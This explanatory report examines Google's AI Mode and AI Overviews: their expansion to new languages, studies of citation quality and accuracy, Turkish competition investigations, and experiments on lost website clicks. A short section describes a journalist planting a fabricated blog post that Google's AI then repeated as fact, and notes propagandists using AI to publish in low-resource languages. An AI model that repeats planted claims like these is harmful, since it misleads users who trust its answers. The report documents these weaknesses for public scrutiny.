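- **Asia:** Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Mongolian, Pashto, Tajik and Turkmen
- **Europe:** Irish, Latvian, Maltese, Romansh, Welsh and Western Frisian
- **The Americas and the Pacific:** Quechua and Maori

The list includes seven of the thirteen sub-Saharan languages and three of the five official EU languages added in February. Burmese, Oromo and Pashto each have tens of millions of speakers. Belebele, an older reading test in 122 language variants, covers some of the 22, but it uses questions translated from English, so it can't measure how well a model answers questions about life in Myanmar or Ethiopia.

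This gap is common for smaller languages. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* (2026) points out that low-resource languages are under-represented in the tests developers use as well as in training data. When a developer adds such a language, people outside the company may therefore have no easy way to check the result.

### Google's claims about quality

When Google added languages in October 2025, Budaraju wrote that the company's custom Gemini model let AI Mode "truly grasp the subtleties of local languages". *Supercharging Search for India* used almost the same words about Bengali, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu, and added that the model "goes beyond simple translation".

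Both statements are about a model older than Gemini 3 and languages added before February, so they aren't evidence about Wolof or Welsh. The later *Global PIQA* results partly support them for the seven Indian languages. In their native scripts, the best model scored 99% on the translated questions in all seven. On the local questions, it scored from 91% in Tamil to 100% in Urdu. The models evidently handled the languages well, but their knowledge of local life was less even, although the local questions may have been harder in Tamil.

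Google's more recent wording is a little more careful. In *AI for everyone in every language*, Manyika (2026) describes the company as "moving beyond traditional text translation" toward models that understand languages as people use them. This describes what Google is working toward, so it could be true even if Gemini has not mastered any particular language.

In May 2026, Reid told the Indian broadcaster NDTV that AI Mode had been easier to expand than earlier features because its models were more multilingual by design. She said some of those features had taken "months or even years" to reach every country and language. Search Engine Journal's *Google Says AI Mode Can Now Scale Faster Across Languages* notes that she gave no timelines or data for comparison.

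Her explanation is plausible. With one multilingual model, Google doesn't have to build a new system for Kyrgyz, and it went from one language to 98 entries less than a year after AI Mode's first public test. But other factors also affected the pace, since AI Mode reached France and Turkey months after Google had added their languages. Quick expansion also doesn't show that the answers are equally good in every language. If adding a language takes little work, Google can more easily add one in which the model is mediocre.

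When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported scores of 91.8% on MMMLU, a set of academic questions translated from English into 14 languages, and 93.4% on the first version of *Global PIQA*. MMMLU doesn't include Turkish, and it covers only two of the 53 languages added in February, Swahili and Yoruba.

Both scores are averages, which can hide very poor performance in one language. In a test of 136 varieties, a fall from 95% to 63% in one variety would lower the average by less than a quarter of a percentage point. Both scores are also for Gemini 3 Pro, which users could select in AI Mode only in English. The current default, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, came out too late to be included in either *MSQA* or *Global PIQA*.

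Neither Budaraju's October announcement nor Fox's February post includes a score or an error rate for AI Mode in any language. Google's help page lists the languages alphabetically and doesn't show that there is far more text and testing for Turkish than for Turkmen, the next language on the list.

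## Accuracy and sources in different languages

A language model can write well in a language and still have little evidence for what it writes. It learns grammar and phrasing from any text in the language, including novels, forum posts and song lyrics. But to answer a particular question from the web, Google Search has to find a page that contains the answer, and in many languages no such page exists.

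Suppose a mother in Senegal asks AI Mode in Wolof when her baby should have a first measles vaccination. Most official health information in Senegal is in French. If Search uses a French page and links to it, she can check the answer only if she reads French. If it uses only Wolof pages, it will have few to cite. The model could also answer from its training data, which probably includes far more about American medicine than about Senegalese medicine. The United States gives the first dose at 12 to 15 months, while many African countries give it at nine months. If the answer gave the American age, it would be wrong but just as fluent in Wolof as a correct one.

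English pages can't fill all the gaps, because the local questions that Chen and colleagues collected rarely had readily available evidence in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best without web search, but the researchers left it out of their web search test because they couldn't connect it to the search system the other models used. It is unclear how much retrieved pages would have helped Gemini.

### Mental health answers in seven languages

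*Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources that AI products cite in different languages. Between 25 June and 20 July 2026, seven testers asked Google's AI Overviews and the free versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, questions about mental health and recorded every source in the answers.

The testers asked 20 questions in English and three of them in Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. The three were about how depression is diagnosed, where to get help with suicidal thoughts, and which sources of mental health information are most trustworthy. They asked each question five times alone and five times with a request to list sources, which makes 30 responses per product in each of the six other languages.

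On these three questions, answers had an average of 12.3 sources in English and 9.2 in the other languages. Spanish came closest to English with 11.2, and Twi had the fewest with 7.1. These averages combine three products with very different results. ChatGPT's count fell from 17.5 in English to 4.3 in Twi, while Perplexity's stayed between 8.6 and 10.2 in every language. Much of the overall drop therefore came from ChatGPT, and the averages don't show how large the drop was for Google.

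The clearest result for Google alone is that nine of its 30 Hindi responses (30%) had no sources. Each question accounts for ten of the 30, so a single question that regularly failed could have produced all nine. Still, Hindi made up only 8% of Google's 380 responses across all languages, but a third of the 27 that had no sources. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and was one of the first languages Google added to AI Mode after English.

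Nguyen and colleagues also counted how many citations led to a national web domain for the language, such as .jp for Japanese. For all three products combined, the share was 38.0% for Japanese and Spanish together, 20.8% for Ukrainian and Hindi, and 3.3% for Twi and Nepali. Spanish alone had only 11.3%, so Japanese must have had around 65% or more.

Many of the Spanish answers cited Spanish-language pages from the United States government, such as MedlinePlus health pages. When the researchers also counted pages in the right language on other domains, the share of local sources rose to 46.2% for Spanish and from 2.5% to 37.6% for Twi. Ukrainian answers drew heavily on pages that foreign governments had written for refugees. The number of local sources seemed to depend on what institutions had published in each language, and only loosely on how much text existed in that language overall.

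A page in the reader's language can still be less useful if it was written for another country. Someone in Madrid can learn the symptoms of depression from an American page in Spanish, but an American crisis line won't help them much. The testers were all in the United States, which may have made American pages more common in their results. A Spanish speaker in Madrid or a Twi speaker in Accra might get more local results.

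Google didn't give more sources when asked for them. In English, it gave an average of 13.4 without the request and 12.3 with it. Not every source was relevant. One Hindi answer about diagnosing depression linked to tickets for the musical *Hamilton*, apparently because psychiatrists use a questionnaire called the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale.

### The same questions in Chinese and English

Chinese has far more web pages than Twi, and Google's Chinese answers had plenty of sources. For *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), Li, Guan and colleagues took 500 English queries that people had typed into Bing and machine-translated them into Chinese. They checked 100 of the translations and found all 100 acceptable. They ran both versions of the queries on Google from Milan between 20 June and 10 July 2026.

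| | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Queries with an AI Overview | 97.6% | 97.0% |
| Websites cited per AI Overview | 18.6 | 16.7 |
| Different websites cited in total | 2,843 | 2,677 |

Only 179 websites appeared in both the Chinese and English answers, or about 6% of those in the Chinese answers. The text of the answers was much more alike. The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. The median similarity between the Chinese and English answers was 0.79, where 1 is the highest possible score. Similar answers can contain the same mistake, and the researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct or whether the cited pages supported them.

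The small overlap may not be due to language. Chinese answers from Google and from Baidu, China's largest search engine, had just as few websites in common. Li and colleagues also counted the Chinese and English editions of Wikipedia as separate websites, which lowered the measured overlap. They didn't run the same English queries twice to see how much the sources vary between identical searches. Still, someone who reads both languages can benefit from asking a question in each, since the answers will probably draw on different pages.

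### How often AI Overviews appear

The figure of about 97% comes from the Milan study, whose queries were mostly requests for information, such as how long to steam artichokes, so it doesn't apply to Google searches in general. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and only 13.7% produced an AI Overview.

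The wording of a search strongly affected whether an AI Overview appeared. One appeared for 64.7% of searches that began with a question word or a verb such as "is" or "can", and for 9.5% of the others. The rate was 84.3% for searches beginning with "how" and 47.9% for those beginning with "who". It was only 3.4% for two-word searches, which are often just names. Slightly more than half of the searches were about sports, which pulled the overall rate down. A user who types "Galatasaray" probably wants the score, and Google has said an ordinary result is enough for that.

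| Topic | Searches | With an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and leisure | 1,185 | 46.1% |
| Science | 1,560 | 39.9% |
| Health | 278 | 26.6% |
| Sports | 28,446 | 9.8% |
| Law and government | 2,924 | 9.6% |
| Politics | 2,166 | 7.5% |

The low rate for politics fits Google's stated caution about sensitive topics, but health is also sensitive, and its rate was nearly twice the average. Google doesn't publish its rules, so it is hard to say whether it deliberately holds back on politics or whether political searches are less likely to be questions.

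Neither study gives a rate for Google as a whole, because many searches never trend and the Bing queries include few of the names and website addresses that people type every day. In the Milan results, Google answered as often in Chinese as in English. It may not do so in languages with few pages, since it is supposed to withhold answers when its confidence in them is low.

### Whether the linked pages support the answer

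Xu and colleagues also measured the credibility of the pages the summaries cited, using a score from 0 to 1 based on expert and public ratings of news sites. Pages cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.732, against 0.611 for all the links on the first page of ordinary results. Half of those ordinary links led to social media and video sites, which lowered the average. The top three ordinary links alone scored slightly higher than the summaries' sources. The score covered only 60% of the cited pages.

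Nearly 30% of the websites cited in the summaries did not appear on the first page of results, so a user can't find all of a summary's sources by reading the results below it. Query fan-out could explain the difference, because a sub-search may find pages that the original search doesn't.

The researchers then used an AI model to split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compare each with the full text of the linked pages.

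| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Not found in the linked pages | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a linked page | 2.7% |
| Linked pages disagreed | 1.4% |

The claims in the last three rows, 11.0% of the total, lacked proper support. In one case, an AI Overview said the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, although a linked page said the spacecraft would only loop around it.

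The true figure is probably lower than 11.0%. The researchers couldn't read linked posts and videos on social media, and some of the missing evidence may have been there. If all of it was, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them, so a correct temperature could look like an error. The AI checker seems to have been reliable, since people who reviewed 100 of its decisions agreed with 98.

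Better sources didn't reliably lead to better-supported claims. In languages with few good pages, such as Wolof, new pages would give Search something to cite but wouldn't stop the model from adding details that aren't in them.

### Accuracy before and after Gemini 3

A claim can be true even if none of the linked pages supports it, so accuracy has to be tested separately. The AI start-up Oumi did this for the New York Times, whose article The Star carried as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi asked Google Search 4,326 factual questions from SimpleQA, a test made by OpenAI, before and after the switch to Gemini 3.

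| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
| Correct answers | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the links didn't fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Answers both correct and fully supported | About 54% | About 40% |

Google's answers became more accurate but harder to check. For example, an AI Overview said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, when the correct year is 1986. One of its three links was to a Facebook post that didn't mention the opening, and another was to a Wikipedia page that gave both years.

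The 56% counts whole answers, while the 11.0% that Xu and colleagues found counts single claims. An average AI Overview in their study had about 13 claims, so even a low error rate affects many summaries. They found at least one claim without proper support in 58% of the summaries they checked. Both studies suggest that more than half of AI Overviews include something their linked pages don't support, usually in a small part of the answer. On its blog, Oumi called half of AI Overviews "untrustworthy", which is too strong for a correct answer with one unsupported detail.

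Google told the New York Times that the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson Ned Adriance pointed out that SimpleQA contains some wrong answers and that its questions aren't what people actually search for. The second objection is fair. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* explains that SimpleQA's makers chose questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so errors should be less common in everyday searches. Oumi also checked the answers with its own AI model, which can make mistakes. But both rounds used the same test, so its flaws are less likely to explain the rise from 37% to 56%.

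In its defence, Google also said that Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time in the company's own testing, and that AI Overviews do better because they draw on search results. Oumi's 9% error rate is consistent with that. If retrieved pages prevent that many errors in English, they would prevent far fewer in a language in which Search finds few useful pages. The error rate in Wolof could then be closer to 28%, or even higher, since the model also has less information about Senegal than about the United States.

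Google has made similar arguments since the first weeks of AI Overviews. In *AI Overviews*, its May 2024 response to complaints, the company admitted to some "odd and erroneous overviews" but added that many of the circulating screenshots were fake. It now puts a notice under the summaries that AI can make mistakes, but the notice doesn't settle who is responsible for them. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

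### Tests of AI Mode

Most of this evidence is about AI Overviews, but the February expansion added languages only to AI Mode. *Google Search* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, covers both. Common Sense Media ran its tests between 19 May and 1 July 2026 from accounts set up for an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old near San Francisco.

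| Test | AI Mode | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a known answer, such as who holds an office | 90–100% correct | 85–90% correct |
| News from the previous few days | About 75% fully correct | About 75% fully correct |
| Questions based on something false | About 80% corrected | About 50% corrected |

The last row, on questions containing false assumptions, shows the clearest difference. AI Mode caught these assumptions more often than AI Overviews did, but still accepted about one in five. For instance, the researchers asked for the final outcome of a US government case against TikTok that was still in court. Both features treated the case as finished, and the AI Overview invented a $400 million settlement.

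When the researchers repeated questions about history, 43% of the repeats produced answers that differed in accuracy, depth or point of view. Of the more than 2,100 citations they examined from the two features, about 29% led to material such as Facebook posts, Reddit threads and YouTube videos, and 30% led to government bodies, universities or peer-reviewed research.

Common Sense Media gave Google its worst rating, mainly because of how the features answered children in crisis. *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) says Google disputed the report when it came out. Google had also told the researchers that it had fixed some of the problems, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The rating concerns children's safety, so it has little relevance to an adult planning a holiday. The accuracy results are more relevant to adults, but they are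 only a rough estimate because they come from a few hundred questions asked from child accounts in one part of California.

All these tests predate AI Mode's current default model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The change from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 raised accuracy but lowered the share of answers that users could fully check, so a newer model may not improve both.

### When only one page has the answer

People can also publish false web pages on purpose. Thomas Germain, a co-host of a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a South Dakota championship he had made up. A day later, Google repeated the ranking and mentioned his victory. Adriance replied that Google's protections block the overwhelming majority of spam, and that most such examples are searches people wouldn't really make.

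Germain succeeded because nobody else had written about the subject. In English, this is true mainly of absurd subjects, but in Faroese or Quechua it may also be true of ordinary ones, such as the side effects of a medicine. One false page could then be the only page Search finds in that language.

Governments have more serious reasons to plant such pages. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with 30 questions based on recent false stories from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did surprisingly well, but NPR advised more caution with the AI summaries in some search engines. It also reported that pro-Kremlin outlets now use AI to produce more articles. The same tools make it easy to publish in languages with few other sources.

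### What carries over to the 53 languages

Twi is the only language in these studies that clearly belongs to the February expansion. It is a variety of Akan, which Google lists as one language. In the mental health study, Google's AI Overviews gave sources in at least 12 of the 30 Twi responses, since at most 18 of its responses in languages other than Hindi lacked them. This suggests that Google can find something to cite for Twi questions, but the evidence comes from three questions asked in the United States and concerns AI Overviews, which the expansion didn't cover.

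The percentages measured in English may not hold in other languages. A claim support rate of 89% depends on having pages that support the claims, and the American searches were about subjects with plenty of coverage. The kinds of error are more likely to carry over, because the same model and method produce the answers. In a new language, the model could still add unsupported details, accept false assumptions or give different answers to the same question.

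The quality of sources will probably vary among the new languages with the number of local pages available. Public institutions publish a great deal in Estonian and Catalan, so answers in those languages may resemble the Japanese ones, with many local sources. Senegal's ministries publish mainly in French and Nigeria's in English. A Wolof or Hausa answer could therefore cite a page from the right country that the reader can't understand, and the citation would still count as a success when measured by national domain.

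Kurdish speakers in Turkey may have the same problem. Turkish public bodies publish mostly in Turkish, so a question in Kurdish about pensions or school registration would probably lead to Turkish-language pages. Many Kurdish speakers also read Turkish and could check the answer there, but those who don't, and so most need an answer in Kurdish, could not.

None of these studies tested Turkish. Turkish is more like Japanese than Spanish in that most of its speakers live in one country with a large web of its own, so answers in Turkish may well cite mostly local pages. No one yet knows how often those pages support the answers, but researchers could find out by repeating the American study with searches that are trending in Turkey.

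## The launch in Turkey and Turkish regulation of Google

Google released AI Overviews and AI Mode in Turkey gradually, so in late February 2026 two people in the same household could see different results pages for the same search. AI Overviews were harder to avoid than AI Mode, which users could choose not to open.

When Google introduced AI Overviews in the United States in 2024, it gave users no setting to turn them off. It added a "Web" filter that shows only ordinary links. Someone in Turkey who doesn't want the summaries can choose this filter after a search, but has to choose it again for each new search.

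Google added Turkish to AI Mode on the day of Budaraju's October announcement, so missing language support can't explain why Turkey got AI Mode months after the 200 or more countries and territories in that announcement.

The reason is not public. ZEO, which had followed the matter closely, offered no explanation. The closest thing to one is in *Where Search Labs & experiments are available*, a help page about Google's programme for testing new search features, where Google writes that it will expand "in a way that is consistent with local regulations and our AI principles". This statement applies to every country, and to experiments more than to finished products.

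If local regulations did hold Google back in Turkey, competition law is the most likely cause, because Turkey's competition regulator has been investigating and fining the company for years.

### What Article 6 forbids

The Turkish Competition Authority enforces Act No. 4054 on the Protection of Competition, and its Competition Board makes the decisions. Article 6 of the Act prohibits the abuse of a dominant position. A company is dominant if it can set things like prices and output largely without regard to its competitors and customers. Dominance itself is legal. To find an infringement, the Board has to define a market, establish that the company dominates it, and show that something the company did there was abusive.

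Abuse can take several forms. A dominant search engine could exclude a competitor by hiding a rival map service from its results. It could exploit businesses that depend on it by listing newspapers only if they provide their articles for free. It could also discriminate, for example by paying one newspaper and refusing to pay another in the same position.

The Board can fine a company up to 10% of its annual turnover and order it to change its conduct. Investigations are slow, so under Article 9 the Board can also impose interim measures if serious and irreparable harm is likely before it reaches a final decision.

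### Search cases before AI answers

The 2018 Android decision was about how people reach Google. Phone makers that wanted to license Android had to put Google's search widget on the home screen and make Google the default search engine. The Board found that both requirements broke the law. It fined Google and imposed obligations on it, according to the Turkish Competition Authority's *Investigation Launched on the Economic Unity Composed of Alphabet Inc* (2026).

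In a later case, opened in January 2023, the Board investigated the boxes that Google places among its search results. These included boxes for weather, sports, translation and videos, and "people also ask", a list of related questions with short answers. The features allegedly pushed other websites down the page and reduced their traffic. According to the Turkish Competition Authority's *Google General Search Investigation Decision Announcement* (2024), the Board ruled that Google was dominant in general search but had not abused its position through these features, so it imposed no fine.

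The announcement is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't explain the Board's reasoning. The Board may have thought that the boxes took too little traffic to matter, or that they took a good deal but helped users enough to justify it. If it thought the loss of traffic was too small, it could reach the opposite decision about AI answers that took more.

Google did less well in other cases. By July 2024 the Turkish Competition Authority had fined it a total of 1.25 billion lira in four investigations. That December, according to *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026), the Board fined it about 2.6 billion lira for abusing its dominance in publisher ad servers, the software that websites use to manage their advertising space. Turkish inflation was very high in these years, so the second figure is a smaller increase in real terms than it looks.

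In July 2025 the Board fined Google again, this time over changes to its results page. The 2024 decision had cleared a particular set of boxes, but evidently didn't leave Google free to design the rest of the page.

### From the sports box to the AI Overview

An AI Overview appears in the same part of the page as the boxes the Board examined and can push websites down in the same way. But it can also answer questions that a box can't.

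If a football fan types "Galatasaray maçı kaç kaç bitti?" (what was the final score of the Galatasaray match?), the sports box shows the score and a newspaper loses a visit. The newspaper has little basis for complaining that Google took its work, since the score is a fact that anyone can report.

The fan then types "Galatasaray neden kaybetti?" (why did Galatasaray lose?). To answer that, somebody has to have watched the match and written about it. Google can produce an AI Overview from the newspapers' match reports and place it above the links to them. The overview then competes with those reports on a results page where the newspapers need to appear.

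Google can reasonably reply that the Board allowed "People also ask", which also showed text from other websites. AI Overviews link to their sources, and a fan who wants more than a paragraph can still open the match report. The strength of this reply depends largely on how many fans open the report.

AI Mode also competes with chatbots such as ChatGPT, which raises a further problem that weather boxes did not. OpenAI has to persuade people to visit its website or install its app, while Google can offer AI Mode on a page they already use every day. If Google dominates search, a rival has no comparable place to put its own chatbot.

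### The months around the launch

The Board decided on 8 January 2026 to open another Android investigation and announced it on 4 February, two weeks before the AI features launched. The investigation followed from an inquiry into mobile ecosystems, which examined how the market had developed since the 2018 decision.

After that decision, Google made the home-screen widget optional and offered phone makers money to include it. The inquiry found that every manufacturer that licensed Android had signed up, and that none had put a rival's search widget on the home screen. Google also made most of its requirements about default search optional, again offering payments to manufacturers that met them. The Turkish Competition Authority suspected that the payments were influencing manufacturers' choices, and that the agreement gave Google Search an even broader advantage through the Chrome browser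 and Google's voice assistant.

The Board is also reconsidering Google's rule that manufacturers licensing Android may not develop or use other operating systems based on the same open-source code. In 2018 it found no infringement in this rule, but it now thinks the rule may harm competition. The new investigation also covers Google's programme for verifying Android developers.

All of this concerns AI only indirectly. A question typed into the widget goes to Google's results page, which may show an AI Overview. If the Board forced Google to give up some of these defaults, some of those questions would go to other companies' search engines and chatbots.

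On 3 April the Turkish Competition Authority announced an investigation of how Google invoices its advertising customers (*A decision to Launch an Investigation on the Economic Unity*, 2026). Four days later it announced a much wider inquiry into artificial intelligence. The Authority's *Competition Authority Launched Sector Inquiry on AI* (2026) describes a market forming around data, computing power and platform ecosystems. The Authority's concerns include barriers to entry and users becoming locked in to one provider, according to Mondaq's *Turkish Competition Authority Launches Sector Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence*.

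The Authority uses a sector inquiry to study a market without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The findings may influence later policy. They can also lead to a case against a particular company, as they did in the mobile inquiry.

### Did competition law delay the launch?

Google has held back a product in Turkey over competition law before. In December 2019, after the Board rejected its revised contracts with phone makers, Google told its Turkish partners that it could not work with them on new Android phones for the Turkish market. Given that precedent, Google might well have hesitated to put AI answers at the top of a results page that the Board had fined it over only months earlier.

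The timing of the launch doesn't fit this explanation very well, though. If Google was waiting for the pressure to ease, February 2026 was an odd time to launch, because the Authority had announced the new Android investigation two weeks before. There is also no sign that the Board had approved the AI features in advance, and it began examining them six months after the launch.

Google may also have needed time to reach agreements with publishers. When the Board examined the features, it looked at Google's contracts with news publishers on the use of their content. If Google negotiated some of these before the launch, that could explain part of the delay, but the Authority's announcement doesn't give their dates. France, where Google also launched late, has a history of disputes between the company and the press. Competition law remains a plausible explanation for the delay in Turkey, but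 there is no direct evidence for it.

### Personal data and blocked pages

On 11 February, a week before the launch, Turkey's data protection authority announced an inquiry into the voice assistant Google Assistant. Assistant is a separate product from AI Mode, so the inquiry is weak evidence about why the launch came when it did. AI Mode could raise similar data protection questions, since its personalised answers also use personal data.

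Turkish courts and authorities can also order companies to block or remove web pages, mainly under Law No. 5651 on internet publications. They have used such powers on an AI system's output at least once. In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked access to some posts by Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, after it generated insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

That case did not involve Google, and the method would be hard to apply to AI Overviews. Grok had published its answers as posts on X, each with its own address, so the court could single them out. An AI Overview usually exists only on the results page of the person who searched, and the next person may get different wording. An order to remove the pages it draws on would be easier to carry out, but the model might still generate their content from its training.

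### The investigation of AI Overviews and AI Mode

On 27 August 2026 the Board opened a preliminary inquiry into the two features. Rijo quotes the four questions it examined. Two of them resemble the case Google won in 2024, and the other two are new.

| Question in the inquiry | Who might be harmed | Did the 2024 case cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Have the features changed how people find information and reduced visits to websites? | News publishers and other content creators | Yes, for the older search boxes |
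| Are the terms of Google's content agreements unfair? | News publishers | No |
| Do the features exclude others from the market? | News publishers, other content creators and AI chatbots | Partly, for websites but not for chatbots |
| Does Google treat publishers differently when it selects or licenses content? | News publishers | No |

Google can use the 2024 decision to defend itself against claims about lost traffic, but the decision helps little against claims about contracts and discrimination. Even if AI Overviews took no more visits from websites than the weather box did, the Board could still find that Google had used publishers' work on unfair terms.

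The Board acted on its findings within six weeks, ordering interim measures at its meeting of 8 October. On 2 November the Authority announced these measures and a full investigation under Article 6. The case names five companies, including Google's parent Alphabet and its Turkish advertising subsidiary, which are treated as one.

The Board had taken the same two steps against Meta, the owner of WhatsApp, earlier in the year. The Turkish Competition Authority's *It was Decided to Initiate an Investigation and Impose an Interim Measure* (2026) dates the decision to investigate Meta to 14 May and its announcement to 5 June. A gap of about three weeks therefore seems normal and doesn't suggest that the Authority hesitated over Google.

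According to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Google'ın yapay zekâ hizmetlerine soruşturma! Rekabet Kurulundan geçici tedbir kararı* (2026), the Authority reported a "strong suspicion" of discriminatory and exploitative practices towards news publishers. Antitrust Intelligence's *Turkish Regulatory Pressure Mounts Over Google’s AI Features* (2026) describes the suspected conduct as exclusionary and exploitative. Türkiye Gazetesi's description fits the interim measures better, because the measures address the treatment of publishers and do not help rival chatbots.

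In Turkey, while the investigation runs, Google must offer news publishers terms that don't discriminate between them and that reflect the economic value of their content. It must also let publishers decide whether its AI features may use their work, and it can't make those who refuse less visible in the rest of Google Search.

A newspaper could thus keep its report on the Galatasaray match out of AI Overviews and still appear among the ordinary links below. Before the order, it had no such guarantee in Turkey. It may have to wait, since Rijo notes that the announcement sets no deadline and doesn't specify a technical method. The announcement also includes no method for calculating an article's value. The Board and Google could easily disagree about that, because a single AI answer may take one sentence from a newspaper and the rest from elsewhere.

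The measures protect only news publishers. The Board also asked about other content creators, but travel bloggers, for example, get no new right to refuse. The Board may have found weaker evidence of harm to their sites, or may have considered news more urgent.

Turkish users keep both features because the Board did not order Google to withdraw them. If many newspapers refuse to let Google use their articles, an AI Overview about a Turkish news story would have to rely on the remaining publishers, foreign media or social media posts. The order could improve newspapers' position but make some Turkish answers noticeably worse, at least until Google offers terms that the papers accept.

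If the Board finds an infringement, Google could face a fine and have to change its practices permanently, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish watchdog opens probe into Google’s AI-generated summaries*, which also describes publishers' worries about losing readers. The Board took about seventeen months to decide the earlier case on search boxes. If this one takes as long, the decision will come around March 2028, more than two years after AI answers arrived in Turkey. Until then, the interim measures will matter more to Turkish newspapers than the investigation.

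## What AI answers do to visits to websites

The Turkish Competition Board asked, among other things, whether Google's AI features reduce visits to websites. A newspaper's visitor numbers alone can't show this, because they also change with the news, the season, Google's ranking of pages and the growing use of chatbots. The best evidence comes from an American experiment that hid AI Overviews from some people but not others.

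### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) studied 1,065 desktop users in the United States in January and February 2026. Each installed a Chrome extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. A control group of 396 people saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. The remaining 295 got AI Mode whenever they searched.

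More than 95% of people in the first two groups later said they had noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have clicked more or less to please the researchers.

The extension also recorded when it removed an AI Overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search with and without one. They counted organic clicks, which are clicks on unpaid results that lead to other websites, and zero-click searches, which end without any such click.

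| | Control group | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches with an AI Overview to show** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| **Other searches** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

AI Overviews reduced organic clicks from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, a fall of 38%. They also raised the share of searches that ended without a click from 54% to 72%, an increase of 18 percentage points, or 33%.

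These figures are from the first version of the study, published in April. The revised results, which Agarwal presented in *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (2026), are slightly larger: 39.8% fewer organic clicks and 34.5% more zero-click searches. Ad clicks didn't change in either version.

On searches without an AI Overview, where the extension changed nothing, the two groups behaved almost alike. A large difference would have suggested that the groups were different to begin with.

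The 39.8% applies only to searches with AI Overviews, which made up about four in ten searches in the study. Across all searches, the control group made 0.52 organic clicks per search, 19% fewer than the 0.64 in the group without AI Overviews. Part of that difference comes from a small gap on the other searches, which was probably due to chance. Excluding that gap, the overall loss is about 16%.

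Nearly all the effect came from AI Overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. On those searches, the first ordinary result received an average of 0.12 clicks per search with the AI Overview and 0.23 without it. AI Overviews further down made no measurable difference, but Google chooses the position, so the searches where they appeared lower may have been of a different kind.

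PPC Land reports that in the revised version the loss was clear for searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. The researchers found no clear effect for people trying to reach a particular website or buy something, although they had fewer of these searches to study. A Turkish newspaper might therefore lose many more visits from people asking about a Galatasaray match than from people searching for the newspaper by name.

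People who saw AI Overviews were no more satisfied with Google than those who didn't. Both groups rated it about 4 out of 5 and said they found information about equally easily. The summaries may still be useful. In Seufert's podcast interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal said that people might not remember a slight convenience when asked about it two weeks later.

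There is some evidence that the effect lasts beyond the two-week main experiment. About 60% of participants kept the extension afterward, and the researchers then swapped the groups. Sen told Seufert that clicks again went up when the AI Overviews were hidden.

### What happened in AI Mode

The third group is the most relevant to the 53 languages Google added in February, which got only AI Mode. People in this group made 0.36 organic clicks per search, nearly a third fewer than the control group. The researchers counted a whole conversation as one search. If they had counted each follow-up question separately, the figure for AI Mode would have been even lower.

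This result is much less certain than the one for AI Overviews. Many people in the group removed the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed were no longer a random selection. Agarwal and Sen treat the comparison as exploratory.

The group also rated Google more than a point lower than the control group did, but the extension sent all their searches to AI Mode, even when they only wanted to open their bank's website. People who choose AI Mode for a long question may like it much better, and they may also click less because they came for a long answer.

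### The Pew figures

Before this experiment, the best-known figures came from the Pew Research Center. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the AI Overview in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

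Pew didn't hide AI Overviews from any participants, so Google decided which searches had one. Someone who asks how many grams there are in an ounce may not need to click on anything, with or without a summary. If Google shows AI Overviews mainly for questions like that, results pages with them will get fewer clicks even if the summaries have no effect. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of the search and for differences between people, and the gap in clicks remained. They couldn't adjust for some other factors, such as how short a good answer would be, and they make no claim about what caused the gap.

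They also saved the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches. By then, some pages would have gained or lost an AI Overview, and some links would have changed. This may be one reason Pew found so few clicks. In Agarwal and Sen's control group, 40% of all searches led to at least one click.

The experiment suggests that Pew's comparison was roughly right. In the control group, searches with an AI Overview had 40% fewer organic clicks than searches without one. The true effect, measured by hiding the summaries, was a 38% reduction. Without the summaries, the searches that Google had picked for AI Overviews would have received nearly as many clicks as the others.

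### Wikipedia in three languages

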